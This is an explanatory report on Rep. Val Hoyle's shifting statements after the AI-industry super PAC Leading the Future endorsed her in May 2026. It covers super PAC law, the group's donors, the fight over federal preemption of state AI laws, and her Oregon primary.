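# Rep. Val Hoyle's shifting response to Leading the Future's endorsement, May 2026

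## Leading the Future and the rules for super PACs

On 8 May 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, endorsed three Democratic US House members, including Val Hoyle of Oregon. When the news site Transformer asked about the endorsement, Hoyle first distanced herself from the group, then issued a series of revised statements accepting its support. Almost everything known about the exchange comes from one Transformer article, *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. The details are hard to follow without some knowledge of campaign finance law and the dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States.

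### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs, which date from 2010, to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, in which the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to a later related case, *SpeechNow*. Individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may give to a super PAC without limit. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, lists foreign nationals and federal contractors among the exceptions in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. A super PAC must report its donors.

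It spends the money mostly on advertising, in the form of independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these by two conditions. First, the advertisement expressly urges voters to elect or defeat a clearly identified candidate, in explicit words ("Smith for Congress") or in terms that a reasonable person could read only one way. Second, the buyer has not consulted or cooperated with the candidate or the candidate's agents, or acted at their request or suggestion.

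To decide whether an advertisement is coordinated, the FEC looks at who paid for it, what it contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. The third factor usually matters most for a super PAC, since it pays for its own advertisements and they name a candidate. Their dealings can meet the test without a formal agreement if the candidate asked for the advertisement, took a material part in decisions about its audience or timing, or passed on campaign plans in a discussion that shaped it. A consultant who works for both the super PAC and the campaign can also make an advertisement coordinated by passing such information between them.

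Under an exemption for policy questions, a candidate can answer an inquiry about positions on legislation without coordinating with whoever asked, as long as the candidate does not discuss the campaign's plans or needs. Hoyle had filled out a questionnaire from a non-profit in Leading the Future's network before the endorsement. If her answers kept to policy, the questionnaire would not prevent later advertising from counting as independent.

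If the spending is coordinated with the campaign, the law treats it as an in-kind contribution, meaning a gift of goods or services, which super PACs may not make to candidates. The super PAC must therefore keep its money from reaching the candidate, and it pays broadcasters, printers and online platforms instead. The campaign that benefits does not have to report the spending, according to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*. A candidate can truthfully deny receiving any money from a group that is spending heavily on her behalf. She also has nothing to refund, as she would if an ordinary political committee had sent a cheque. When opponents call on her to "reject" super PAC money, she can only disown the support in public, and the super PAC may keep advertising regardless.

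Super PACs must disclose independent expenditures in their regular FEC reports and in special reports due within 24 or 48 hours, so large purchases close to an election become public quickly. Each advertisement must carry the full name of the committee that paid for it, but the money may have come from another committee.

### Donors and structure

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and said it had more than $100 million in commitments. The launch statement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described a bipartisan operation that would back "pro-innovation candidates" and oppose politicians who wanted to restrict or delay AI development. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

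Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt is the chief executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto, who spoke for the group about the Hoyle endorsement, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

Leading the Future has very few donors. It reported $50.1 million in contributions to the FEC for 2025 (Leading the Future, 2026). Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in equal shares from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, gave $12.5 million, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave the same amount. The AI search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, the only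 contribution in the first quarter, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). By the end of March, the super PAC had raised roughly $75 million, about two thirds of it from Andreessen Horowitz and one third from the Brockmans.

Four people had paid for nearly everything: the Brockmans, who are a couple, and Andreessen and Horowitz, who are business partners.

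OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors. In *'I got crushed'*, a June 2026 Los Angeles Times report, Wieder writes that the AI companies stress their independence from the political groups, but that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. Two other backers the group named at its launch, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, do not appear in the lead committee's filings up to March. Conway gave $500,000 to one of its affiliates instead.

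The group announces much larger fundraising totals than it reports in its FEC filings. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, but NOTUS reported that this figure includes money raised by affiliated super PACs and non-profits. The super PACs alone reported $50.8 million to the FEC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the announced total had passed $140 million by mid-April 2026. The non-profits presumably account for much of the difference, but outsiders cannot check because non-profits do not have to disclose their donors.

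Leading the Future had bought no candidate advertising in its own name. It passes money to two other super PACs that buy the advertisements. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. Each received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Think Big paid for the advertisements that supported Hoyle, so its name would have appeared in the small print.

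The fourth part of the network, Build American AI, sent Hoyle the questionnaire. It is a non-profit advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, and a dark money group, meaning that it is politically active and need not disclose its donors. It pays for issue advertising, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported plans to spend at least $10 million on it by the spring of 2026. In February 2026 the group claimed 500,000 supporters, though Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to get people to sign up.

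### Preemption and the state laws at stake

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. By May 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI, but several states had passed their own, and the industry's main political aim was to stop states from passing more.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, illustrates what was at stake. It requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. Suppose Congress then passed a law that required companies to publish their protocols but did not require them to report incidents. If the federal law were a ceiling, meaning that it replaced state law, New York's reporting duty would disappear. If it were a floor, meaning a minimum that states could exceed, the duty would stand. Politicians who favour "a national standard" can mean either.

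A bare moratorium goes further than a ceiling because it blocks state laws without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium in July after opposition from both parties, and Leading the Future launched the following month.

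In November 2025 President Trump also called for one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and an executive order followed in December. Leading the Future supported an attempt to put preemption into that year's defence bill. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework. It was a request to Congress and changed no law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). The framework asked Congress to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers, shield developers from lawsuits, and avoid creating a new regulatory agency (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV OnPoint*, 2026).

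Opponents of this approach could still support federal rules. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, wanted Congress to set strong minimum standards and leave states free to exceed them.

### What the group wanted

Leading the Future says it favours regulation, so long as it is national. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the day of the endorsements that the group's stated main goal was to elect candidates from both parties who support federal AI policy and so avoid a state-by-state approach. Vlasto spoke of a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that would create jobs, win the race against China and protect children and other users. The group had not endorsed any specific bill, although Build American AI had voiced support for the White House framework.

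Critics of Leading the Future think the federal framework is meant mainly to get rid of stricter state rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks technology money in politics, describes the network as an effort to head off stronger state protections in areas such as liability. In April 2026, advocacy organisations sent a letter urging a group of Democrats to refuse the network's support. The letter listed public worries about jobs, deepfakes, harm to children and "the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies".

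These two accounts differ less than they seem to. A federal law could be strict or weak, and the group has not endorsed a bill that would show which it wants. What it has supported and opposed is better evidence. The White House framework places a light burden on developers. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (July 2026), Vlasto denied that the group was against state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act. But the group supported the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, and it spent millions against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version. The group seems to accept some regulation, including the occasional state law, if the burden on developers is modest.

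### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future's design came from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC that supported crypto-friendly candidates in the 2024 elections, also had Andreessen Horowitz as one of its largest donors and worked through separate affiliates for each party. Vlasto was its spokesman. Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025) pointed out that the two groups described their mix of super PACs and non-profits in the same words.

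The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists $195.8 million in disbursements by Fairshake for 2023 and 2024, close to the $200 million that reports usually cite, but this includes money it passed to other committees. Fairshake and its two affiliates, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress, spent about $133 million on independent expenditures. About $10 million of that went to opposing Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. The network also helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. The next Congress passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens with a value tied to an ordinary currency.

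Voters put up little resistance to any of this. Transformer attributes this to voters caring much less about crypto than about the cost of living, which let candidates accept Fairshake's help with almost no political damage. That is the reporters' judgement and isn't based on a study of the 2024 vote. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and also assumed that its help would do candidates little political harm.

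### Public First

Unlike Fairshake, Leading the Future faced a well-funded opponent from within its own industry. That opponent, Public First, is a political network that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave it $20 million in February 2026 and is its main donor on record.

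The network opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the gift. Carson has said that preemption would follow naturally from a comprehensive federal law. The two networks therefore disagree mostly about what Congress must enact before it preempts state laws.

Public First is structured much like its rival, with one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC), one for Republicans (Defending Our Values PAC) and a third for both. Its central organisation is a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors either. In mid-April Carson said the non-profit had more than $50 million in cash, about as much as Leading the Future's lead committee, while the three super PACs had less than $3 million between them. Some of the non-profit's money could not be used for campaigning, because Anthropic had barred the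 use of its donation to influence elections.

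## The endorsement of 8 May 2026 and the three Democrats who received it

Leading the Future announced the endorsements in an Axios exclusive on 8 May. The group was backing three more Democrats, all incumbents, in upcoming primaries: Val Hoyle in Oregon's 4th District, Rob Menendez in New Jersey's 8th and Ritchie Torres in New York's 15th.

Josh Vlasto gave one statement for all three. He said the group was "proud to support these leaders" and wanted "a broad coalition of policymakers at the federal and state level" who would put "the politics and extremes aside" and pass a national framework for AI. He gave no reason for choosing any one of the three and did not mention preemption.

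Axios added that all three had said AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment, but it did not specify which member gave which reason. Leading the Future also says it wants regulation, provided that Congress writes it, so the endorsements were less odd than this remark makes them look. The members' earlier statements on state AI laws are a better test of whether they agreed with the group. Hoyle and Menendez had both signed a letter against preemption less than six months earlier.

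### Hoyle's district and career

Oregon's 4th District runs down the coast from the Lincoln City area to the California border and inland to the Cascades. It includes Eugene, Springfield, Corvallis and Roseburg, according to *4th District Rep. Val Hoyle faces criticism on economy* (Hansen-White, 2026), a report for the public radio station KLCC. Hoyle has represented the district since 2023 and was seeking a third term.

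Before Congress, Hoyle served in the Oregon House, where she won a seat in 2010 and rose to majority leader. She later won a statewide election for Labor Commissioner, the nonpartisan official who runs the state's Bureau of Labor and Industries. She had led a local charity, United Way of Lane County, and worked in the outdoor sports industry before entering politics. Hoyle told Hansen-White that her family relied on the social safety net when she was growing up and that she was the first of them to go to college. Unions were among her main supporters. Maldonado (2026), in *Two Oregon Democrats are challenging U.S. Rep. Val Hoyle in May primary*, cites data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, showing broad support from unions in transportation, retail, groceries and construction.

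Hoyle sits on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee and the Natural Resources Committee, according to *Val Hoyle for House (D-OR-04)*, a profile by the Council for Livable World, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Neither committee is an obvious place to write a general AI law. Of the two AI bills discussed below, both of which she co-sponsored, the House sent the one on elections to Energy and Commerce and the one on nuclear weapons to Armed Services. She could vote for a federal AI framework and persuade colleagues to support it, but she was not in a position to draft one or delay it in committee.

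She belongs to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the Congressional Labor Caucus and the New Democrats, a more centrist and business-friendly group. In late 2025, both the progressive and centrist camps opposed the White House on state AI laws, though belonging to both might pull a member in different directions on technology policy.

### The fight over the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual bill that sets military policy and authorises military spending. Congress treats it as must-pass, so legislators often try to attach unrelated provisions that might fail on their own. Preemption had already failed once, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

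In November, supporters of preemption, including Leading the Future, tried to add it to the defence bill instead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading the effort. They wanted to prevent new rules in New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks.

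Hoyle attacked the White House policy, which Transformer quotes her as calling "outrageous", a "Big Tech backroom deal" and "government overreach". The extracts are short, but "backroom deal" shows that she objected to how the White House was pursuing the policy as well as to the policy itself. "Government overreach" is a type of phrase that Republicans more often use about federal power.

Organised labour also opposed preemption. On 20 November the AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, wrote to House members urging them to oppose any such provision. It argued that preemption would leave states and cities unable to protect workers and the public. It too used the word "outrageous", to describe the technology industry's return to Congress only months after the Senate vote. That month the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) formally opposed adding preemption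 to the defence bill, noting that 38 states had adopted or enacted around 100 AI measures in 2025. Opposing preemption was the expected position for Hoyle, a former labour commissioner and Progressive Caucus member, and carried little political risk.

On 26 November, Hoyle and 80 other House Democrats also signed a letter to the leaders of both chambers, which the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published. They objected that the Senate had already rejected the idea and that putting it in a must-pass bill would avoid public debate and the usual committee work. They also disputed the claim that state rules hold back innovation, arguing that clear rules give people the confidence to use new products. They cited Utah as evidence that states can adapt quickly, because it had passed disclosure requirements for generative AI and then updated them to deal with mental health chatbots.

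California had just enacted SB 53, which sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. The signers also noted that Anthropic had endorsed the law and that OpenAI had said it was "pleased" with the path California had created towards harmonising state and federal rules. OpenAI's president was by then one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

The letter also covered an executive order that President Trump was reportedly preparing. The signers had heard that it might create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that federal agencies might withhold broadband grants and other discretionary money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. They opposed both measures.

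The signers strongly opposed preemption as the White House was then proposing it, but they did not promise to oppose it in every form. Their main complaint was that Congress would block state laws without offering meaningful federal protection in their place. They praised SB 53 for its potential to fit with a future national standard, and they closed by offering to work on "robust federal legislation". A member who signed could, without contradiction, call for a federal framework six months later, or vote for a federal law that replaced state rules if that law was strong enough.

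By 2 December the attempt had apparently failed. Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he and his allies were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The next day the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) released a second letter against preemption, with 44 signers. Hoyle did not sign it, but the provision was already in trouble, and there is no reason to think she had changed her mind in a week.

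The Trump administration issued the executive order anyway. On 12 December Valerie Foushee, who chaired the New Democrats' AI task force, called it "flawed, harmful, and unconstitutional" in a statement from her office, *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration's Unconstitutional Executive Order* (2025). So the more business-friendly of Hoyle's caucuses had also publicly opposed the administration.

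Hoyle voted against the final defence bill on 10 December, but that vote is not evidence of her views on AI. In *REP. Hoyle Statement on Voting Against Irresponsible Military Spending* (2025), which her office released the next day, she objected to adding $8 billion to a request of almost $900 billion, and to funding a department that had failed its last seven audits. She did not mention AI. House members had never voted on preemption by itself. It was one of many provisions in the budget bill, and it was never included in the defence bill. Members' public statements and signatures are therefore a better guide to their views than their votes.

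### Her bills on elections and nuclear weapons

Hoyle's team told Transformer that she had co-sponsored two bills against AI-generated election misinformation. Transformer names one of them, the *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act*, which Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio introduced in June 2024. Hoyle was one of 47 original co-sponsors.

The bill would make it illegal to use an algorithm to deliberately cheat someone out of a vote. It covers false information about when, where and how to vote, who is eligible, how officials count ballots and who has endorsed a candidate. It also covers using algorithms to threaten or deceive voters and election workers. Offenders could face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

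A second part would require a disclaimer from anyone who publishes AI-generated content that simulates or alters a candidate's image or voice, or AI-generated information about voting times, places or requirements. The disclaimer could be a sentence or a small symbol with the letters "AI" in a circle. Developers whose tools can produce such content would have to provide a way to add the disclaimer and, as far as is technically feasible, make it hard to remove. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules and enforce them.

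As drafted, the last part goes well beyond elections. It forbids developers and deployers to offer, license or use a covered algorithm in a way that is not "safe and effective". To meet the "safe" part of that standard, a developer would have to take reasonable measures against harms identified in a pre-release evaluation, consider not releasing the product, and reasonably conclude that substantial harm to individuals was unlikely. The bill's definition of a covered algorithm includes almost any machine-learning system that creates content, ranks information or helps people make decisions. A court or regulator might read the duty narrowly, given the bill's title and purpose. Read literally, it would be a general safety duty on AI developers, which a federal agency would enforce. The bill would not override state law.

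That burden is heavier than the one in the White House framework that Build American AI had supported. But Hoyle's co-sponsorship is limited evidence of her position, because co-sponsoring a bill commits a member to very little and members often do it because they support the general aim. The bill was still in committee when that Congress ended.

Hoyle's other AI bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, led the sponsors, who included several other Republicans. The Council for a Livable World, which endorsed Hoyle in 2024, says she has been active on this issue and on limiting the president's power to order a nuclear strike alone.

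The nuclear bill would restrict the government's use of AI but place no duties on companies that sell it to the public, so an industry group would have little reason to object. The election bill would regulate companies directly, which makes it better evidence that Hoyle was willing to accept federal obligations on AI developers. Her spokesperson went further, telling Transformer that she had "one of the strongest records in Congress" on regulating AI. Her record of two election bills, a nuclear bill and a letter is respectable, but she was not the lead sponsor of either bill described here.

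### The Oregon primary

Axios published news of the endorsement 11 days before the 19 May primary. Oregon was due to start mailing ballots on 29 April, so voters had already begun to receive them.

Hoyle had two opponents. Melissa Bird, a small business owner from Corvallis with a doctorate in social work, had once lobbied for Planned Parenthood in Utah. Daniel Bahlen of Eugene, a former behavioural health worker, had run for the same seat as a Libertarian in 2024. His top priorities were housing and jobs for homeless people, earthquake preparedness and student debt.

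Maldonado reported on 28 April that Hoyle had raised nearly $1 million since January 2025 and had just over $500,000 left at the end of March. Bird had raised about $54,300 and had $2,500 left, while Bahlen had reported no fundraising. Transformer called Hoyle the strong favourite.

Hoyle and Bird agreed on many issues. Both told Hansen-White they wanted to impeach the president, abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE and support Medicare for All. They disagreed over whether Hoyle had done enough. Hoyle pointed to worker protections and more than $31 million in infrastructure investment she had secured while her party was in the minority. Bird argued that voters were tired of playing defence and that career politicians did not know what it was like to live in the current economy. Her husband had lost his job at the federal ocean and weather agency, NOAA, in the administration's cuts.

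Neither Maldonado nor Hansen-White, both writing within two weeks of the endorsement, included AI among the issues they described. AI's closest link to the race was Bird's opposition to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Bird said she would "do everything I can" to fight them, according to Transformer. Data centres are a local matter of land, water and electricity, and a candidate can campaign against them without having a view on federal preemption.

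Campaign money was already an issue. Bird had criticised Hoyle for taking money from corporate-funded political action committees (PACs), said this showed that Hoyle was out of touch with the district, and promised to take no corporate money herself. She was objecting to money from ordinary PACs. Corporations and unions cannot give directly to federal candidates, but PACs they fund can, within legal limits, and candidates decide whether to accept the money. Hoyle could not accept or refuse a super PAC's advertising in this way.

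Few voters would probably care about the distinction. An endorsement from a group funded by technology investors suited Bird's argument, whatever its legal form. It also fit poorly with how Hoyle presented herself. Transformer describes the district as one where appeals to the working class carry significant weight, and Hoyle told Hansen-White that she "speaks up for people who have had to struggle". But Bird had $2,500 in the bank at the end of March and was poorly placed to tell voters about the endorsement.

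Hoyle also faced criticism from the right over her personal finances. Monique DeSpain, an Air Force veteran who had lost to her in 2024 and was seeking the Republican nomination again, had set up a website attacking her for violating congressional stock trading rules, and accused her of withholding information. Hoyle said that the violations arose when her husband switched retirement plans, that the couple had not influenced their financial adviser's decisions, and that she had paid the $200 penalty herself. Because she was already answering questions about stocks and corporate PACs, Hoyle had good reason to be careful about a new source of money.

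Hoyle was likely to win in November if she won in May. She was the incumbent, and she expected voters to turn against the president's party that year. Transformer's description of the 4th District as a safe seat, one that a single party is almost certain to win, is a little strong. Hoyle won in 2024 by close to eight percentage points, with 51.8% of the vote, and the Council for a Livable World warned that a Green candidate with more than 4% "should not be ignored".

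### Torres and Menendez

Ritchie Torres represents part of the Bronx, and Michael Blake was challenging him in the Democratic primary. Torres's donors were an issue in that race too, but over Israel rather than AI. Jewish Insider's *Ritchie Torres challenger Michael Blake endorsed by group that attacked congressman* reported that Blake had accepted an endorsement from a small progressive group that attacked Torres over his relationship with "Jewish donors". Blake's campaign did not respond to Jewish Insider's request for comment.

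Torres and Menendez have shorter public records on AI than Hoyle. The three members' positions compare as follows:

| | Hoyle | Torres | Menendez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original co-sponsor of the election deception bill, June 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed the letter against preemption, 26 November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signed the letter against preemption, 3 December 2025 | No | No | No |

Torres had supported a bill that placed real duties on AI developers, including the broad "safe and effective" standard, but had signed neither letter defending state laws. (The Torres on the December letter is Norma Torres, a different member.) This does not show that he supports preemption, since more than half of House Democrats did not sign the November letter either, and members miss such letters for many reasons. But it meant Leading the Future could endorse him without overlooking a signed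 statement against one of its main causes.

Leading the Future did have to overlook a disagreement with Menendez. He signed the same November letter as Hoyle, and so took the same position on the defence bill and the planned executive order. Transformer pointed out the conflict between Hoyle's views and the group's, but it applied almost as much to Menendez. Hoyle differed from him mostly in tone, since she had also attacked the proposal in her own words.

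Transformer asked all three offices about the endorsement. Menendez's representatives did not respond, and Torres's spokesperson, Benny Stanislawski, did not answer specific questions about it. Only Hoyle's office answered the questions, and her answers then changed several times. It is therefore unclear whether Torres or Menendez sought or welcomed the endorsement. Silence was also safer for them, because it avoided offending Leading the Future or giving opponents a quotation to use.

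### Why the group might back an opponent of preemption

When Transformer asked why Leading the Future was supporting Hoyle in particular, the group declined to explain, and Vlasto repeated the statement about a broad coalition that he had given Axios. The group has offered no other reason.

The group may have been picking likely winners. All three were sitting members of the House, and Hoyle had much more campaign money than her opponents. Helping a candidate who would win anyway doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it can earn goodwill and gives the group a better record to show other politicians. The group had some use for a better record because Jesse Jackson Jr. had recently lost an Illinois primary despite its heavy spending for him.

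The group's later behaviour fits this explanation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found in October that most of its latest spending, about $4.65 million over a month, had gone to uncompetitive races. This included $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Like Hoyle, Moran had a record of wanting to restrict AI. But the group's circumstances had changed a great deal between May and October, so its autumn spending is only weak evidence of its thinking in the spring.

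Another possibility is that the group wanted Hoyle because of her record. The 99 to 1 vote had shown that a bare moratorium could not pass the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes, so a federal framework would almost certainly need Democratic support. Hoyle, a former labour commissioner who had called the last attempt a backroom deal, would be much more useful to the coalition than a Democrat who already favoured preemption, if she could be persuaded to support a federal law that included some protection for workers. This explanation is the closest to Vlasto's talk of a coalition, and it is consistent with the November letter, whose signers had said they were ready to work on federal legislation.

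The group may also have had information that outsiders lack. Transformer does not report Hoyle's answers to the Build American AI questionnaire. They might have shown that she was open to a federal standard that would replace state laws, or they might have been as critical as her earlier statements.

It seems more likely that Leading the Future did not consider past opposition to preemption disqualifying than that it overlooked her position. Someone in the network had sent her a questionnaire, and the November letter was public. The group might have missed one signature, but it endorsed two of the letter's signers on the same day.

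Alex Bores had pushed for the stronger version of New York's RAISE Act and shown that he could get a law passed. Leading the Future's campaign against him suggests that it would oppose a politician who wrote state AI laws, but not one who, like Hoyle or Menendez, had only defended the right of states to pass them. The letter that Hoyle and Menendez signed with 80 others placed no obligations on AI companies, and its signers might still support a federal bill.

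## How Hoyle's statements changed, and the money behind the endorsement

Hoyle's office answered questions about the endorsement several times in one week, and its answers grew friendlier to Leading the Future. Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, also made claims about how the endorsement came about and whether money was involved, and public records support some of them better than others.

### The statements in order

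Most of this timeline comes from Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*. When Transformer first asked about the endorsement, Hoyle replied that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". She said her record spoke for itself and that she was "all for innovation, but not at the cost of people's well-being". None of these remarks mentioned Leading the Future.

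Walrod said Hoyle "did not seek out the endorsement" and learned of it only when the super PAC announced it. He added that she does not "actively seek out the support" of people who are not her constituents, or of "groups that do not advance the common good". That was the closest anyone in her office came to criticising Leading the Future, though Walrod did not say outright that it was such a group.

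Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment, and shortly afterwards it received a new statement from Hoyle. She now said she would not "ignore industry and deny workers a seat at the table", because workers without a seat "are on the menu". She called AI "a reality", said workers and consumers needed protection, and asked for "a broad federal framework based on common sense".

Her office revised this statement several more times. In the last version, Hoyle said Leading the Future had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation". She said she did not think "we can put our heads in the sand and ignore the industry", and that she wanted clear federal rules to protect consumers, bring workers into the discussion and steer AI development so that the United States "doesn't get left behind".

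Hoyle also posted this version on X herself on 13 May, saying she wanted to be "crystal clear". The Corvallis Advocate's *AI Rankles Hoyle and DeSpain Rematch* (2026), a commentary by the Northwest political writer Randy Stapilus, quotes the post at length. The quoted text matches what Transformer printed, apart from small differences in grammar. It also includes the line about the table and the menu, followed by "I'm glad to be a voice at the table."

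Transformer's article dates the exchange to "this week" and the Axios story, published on Friday 8 May, to "last week". The article therefore came out in the week beginning Monday 11 May, probably on or near the 13th. The primary was the following Tuesday.

### Transformer as a source

Transformer, which describes itself as covering "the power & politics of transformative AI", is openly critical of Leading the Future. In August 2025, Shakeel Hashim wrote there that the group's aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". He and Irwin repeated the line in October 2026.

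A publication with that view of the group might be quick to conclude that a politician is giving in to it, so phrases such as "hasty reversal" need some caution. The quotations are more reliable, since Hoyle's own post confirms the only statement that outsiders can check. The article also suggests an innocent explanation for Walrod's mistake about the money, discussed below, which a reporter out to embarrass Hoyle might have left out.

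Transformer is the only source found for Hoyle's first reply, Walrod's remarks and the order of events. The Corvallis Advocate also quotes Hoyle's post, which is the last version of her statement, but it links to Transformer for Walrod's remarks. The order matters most, because without it there is little reason to think that Hoyle gave way to pressure. On timing, Transformer says only that the change came "shortly after" it approached Leading the Future.

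### What changed between the versions

The three statements that Transformer quotes compare as follows:

| | First reply | After Transformer contacted the group | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Not named by Hoyle; Walrod says she did not seek its support | Not named | Named, with a favourable account of its motives |
| The AI industry | Innovation is welcome, but not at people's expense | She refuses to "ignore industry" | It would be wrong to "ignore the industry" |
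| What the law should do | Stop AI from harming "labor or people"; no mention of federal or state law | Protect workers and consumers through a federal framework | Protect consumers, include workers in the discussion and keep the US from falling behind, through federal regulation |

The biggest change is that Hoyle ended up explaining Leading the Future's motives, although the group had declined to tell Transformer why it supported her in particular. Her explanation was also generous, since "a broader coalition around AI regulation" makes the group sound like an ally of regulation in general and leaves out its opposition to state laws.

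Her position on industry changed less. She had said from the start that she favoured innovation, but she no longer attached the condition that it should not harm people's well-being. Instead, she argued that industry was too important to leave out of the discussion. OPB's *AI, data centers take center stage in rematch* (2026), a report by Nathan Wilk of KLCC, later summarised her as saying that workers and companies both needed seats at the table. That goes slightly further than her post, which asked for a seat only for workers and said that nobody should ignore the companies.

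Hoyle's position on workers also changed. In her first reply, regulation was supposed to stop AI from harming labour. In the second statement, workers and consumers both "need to be protected". In the last, the law would protect consumers, while workers would be "part of the conversation". This offered workers less than legal protection, although Hoyle was a former labour commissioner with strong union support. The change may be an accident of hurried drafting, since the post still said that workers without a seat end up on the menu. But the last statement was less clear than the second about what she would demand for workers in a federal bill.

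None of the quoted statements mentions state laws. Hoyle had called the White House's attempt at preemption "outrageous" only months earlier, and repeating that would have been the simplest way to show the endorsement had not changed her mind.

### Whether it was a reversal

The word "backtracked" in Transformer's headline fits Hoyle's office better than Hoyle herself. Walrod had suggested that Leading the Future was not the kind of group whose support Hoyle sought, and a few days later Hoyle publicly explained its endorsement in friendly terms. But she had never rejected the group by name.

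Transformer argues that Hoyle's first reply "would be reasonably interpreted as a criticism", because people worry that the group's donors put industry growth ahead of jobs and safety. This is a fair reading, since a politician who answers a question about a new supporter by talking about harm to workers is usually signalling discomfort. Taken alone, though, her reply was only that AI needs regulation to prevent harm, and Leading the Future describes its own position in much the same way. Transformer also writes that Hoyle "would have been the first" to distance herself publicly from one of the group's endorsements, which implies that she ultimately did not.

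There is less evidence that she changed her policy. She moved from saying that AI needed regulation to saying that it needed federal regulation, which is closer to the group's language. But a federal law can leave state laws standing, and the letter against preemption that she signed in November had also asked for federal legislation. In a September interview that OPB published, she said she wanted federal legislation "quickly" and that industry wanted clarity too, though "they don't agree with all of my positions". She said she had co-sponsored or voted for measures including the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is far stricter than anything Leading the Future has supported.

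Stapilus wrote in The Corvallis Advocate that Hoyle's final statement sounded like "keeping one foot in both sides of the argument". That seems about right. Hoyle reversed her office's attitude to the endorsement and became vaguer about what she wanted from a law, but she did not announce a change in her position on preemption.

### What may have prompted the change

The timing suggests that Leading the Future learned from Transformer's inquiry that Hoyle was keeping her distance, and that someone from the group then contacted her office. Transformer does not report any such contact, and other explanations are possible. Her campaign, in the last days of a primary, might have replied quickly and then thought harder about it. Her staff might have looked up the group and found out how much its affiliate was spending to help her. Or Hoyle might have seen Walrod's answer, disliked it and written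 her own.

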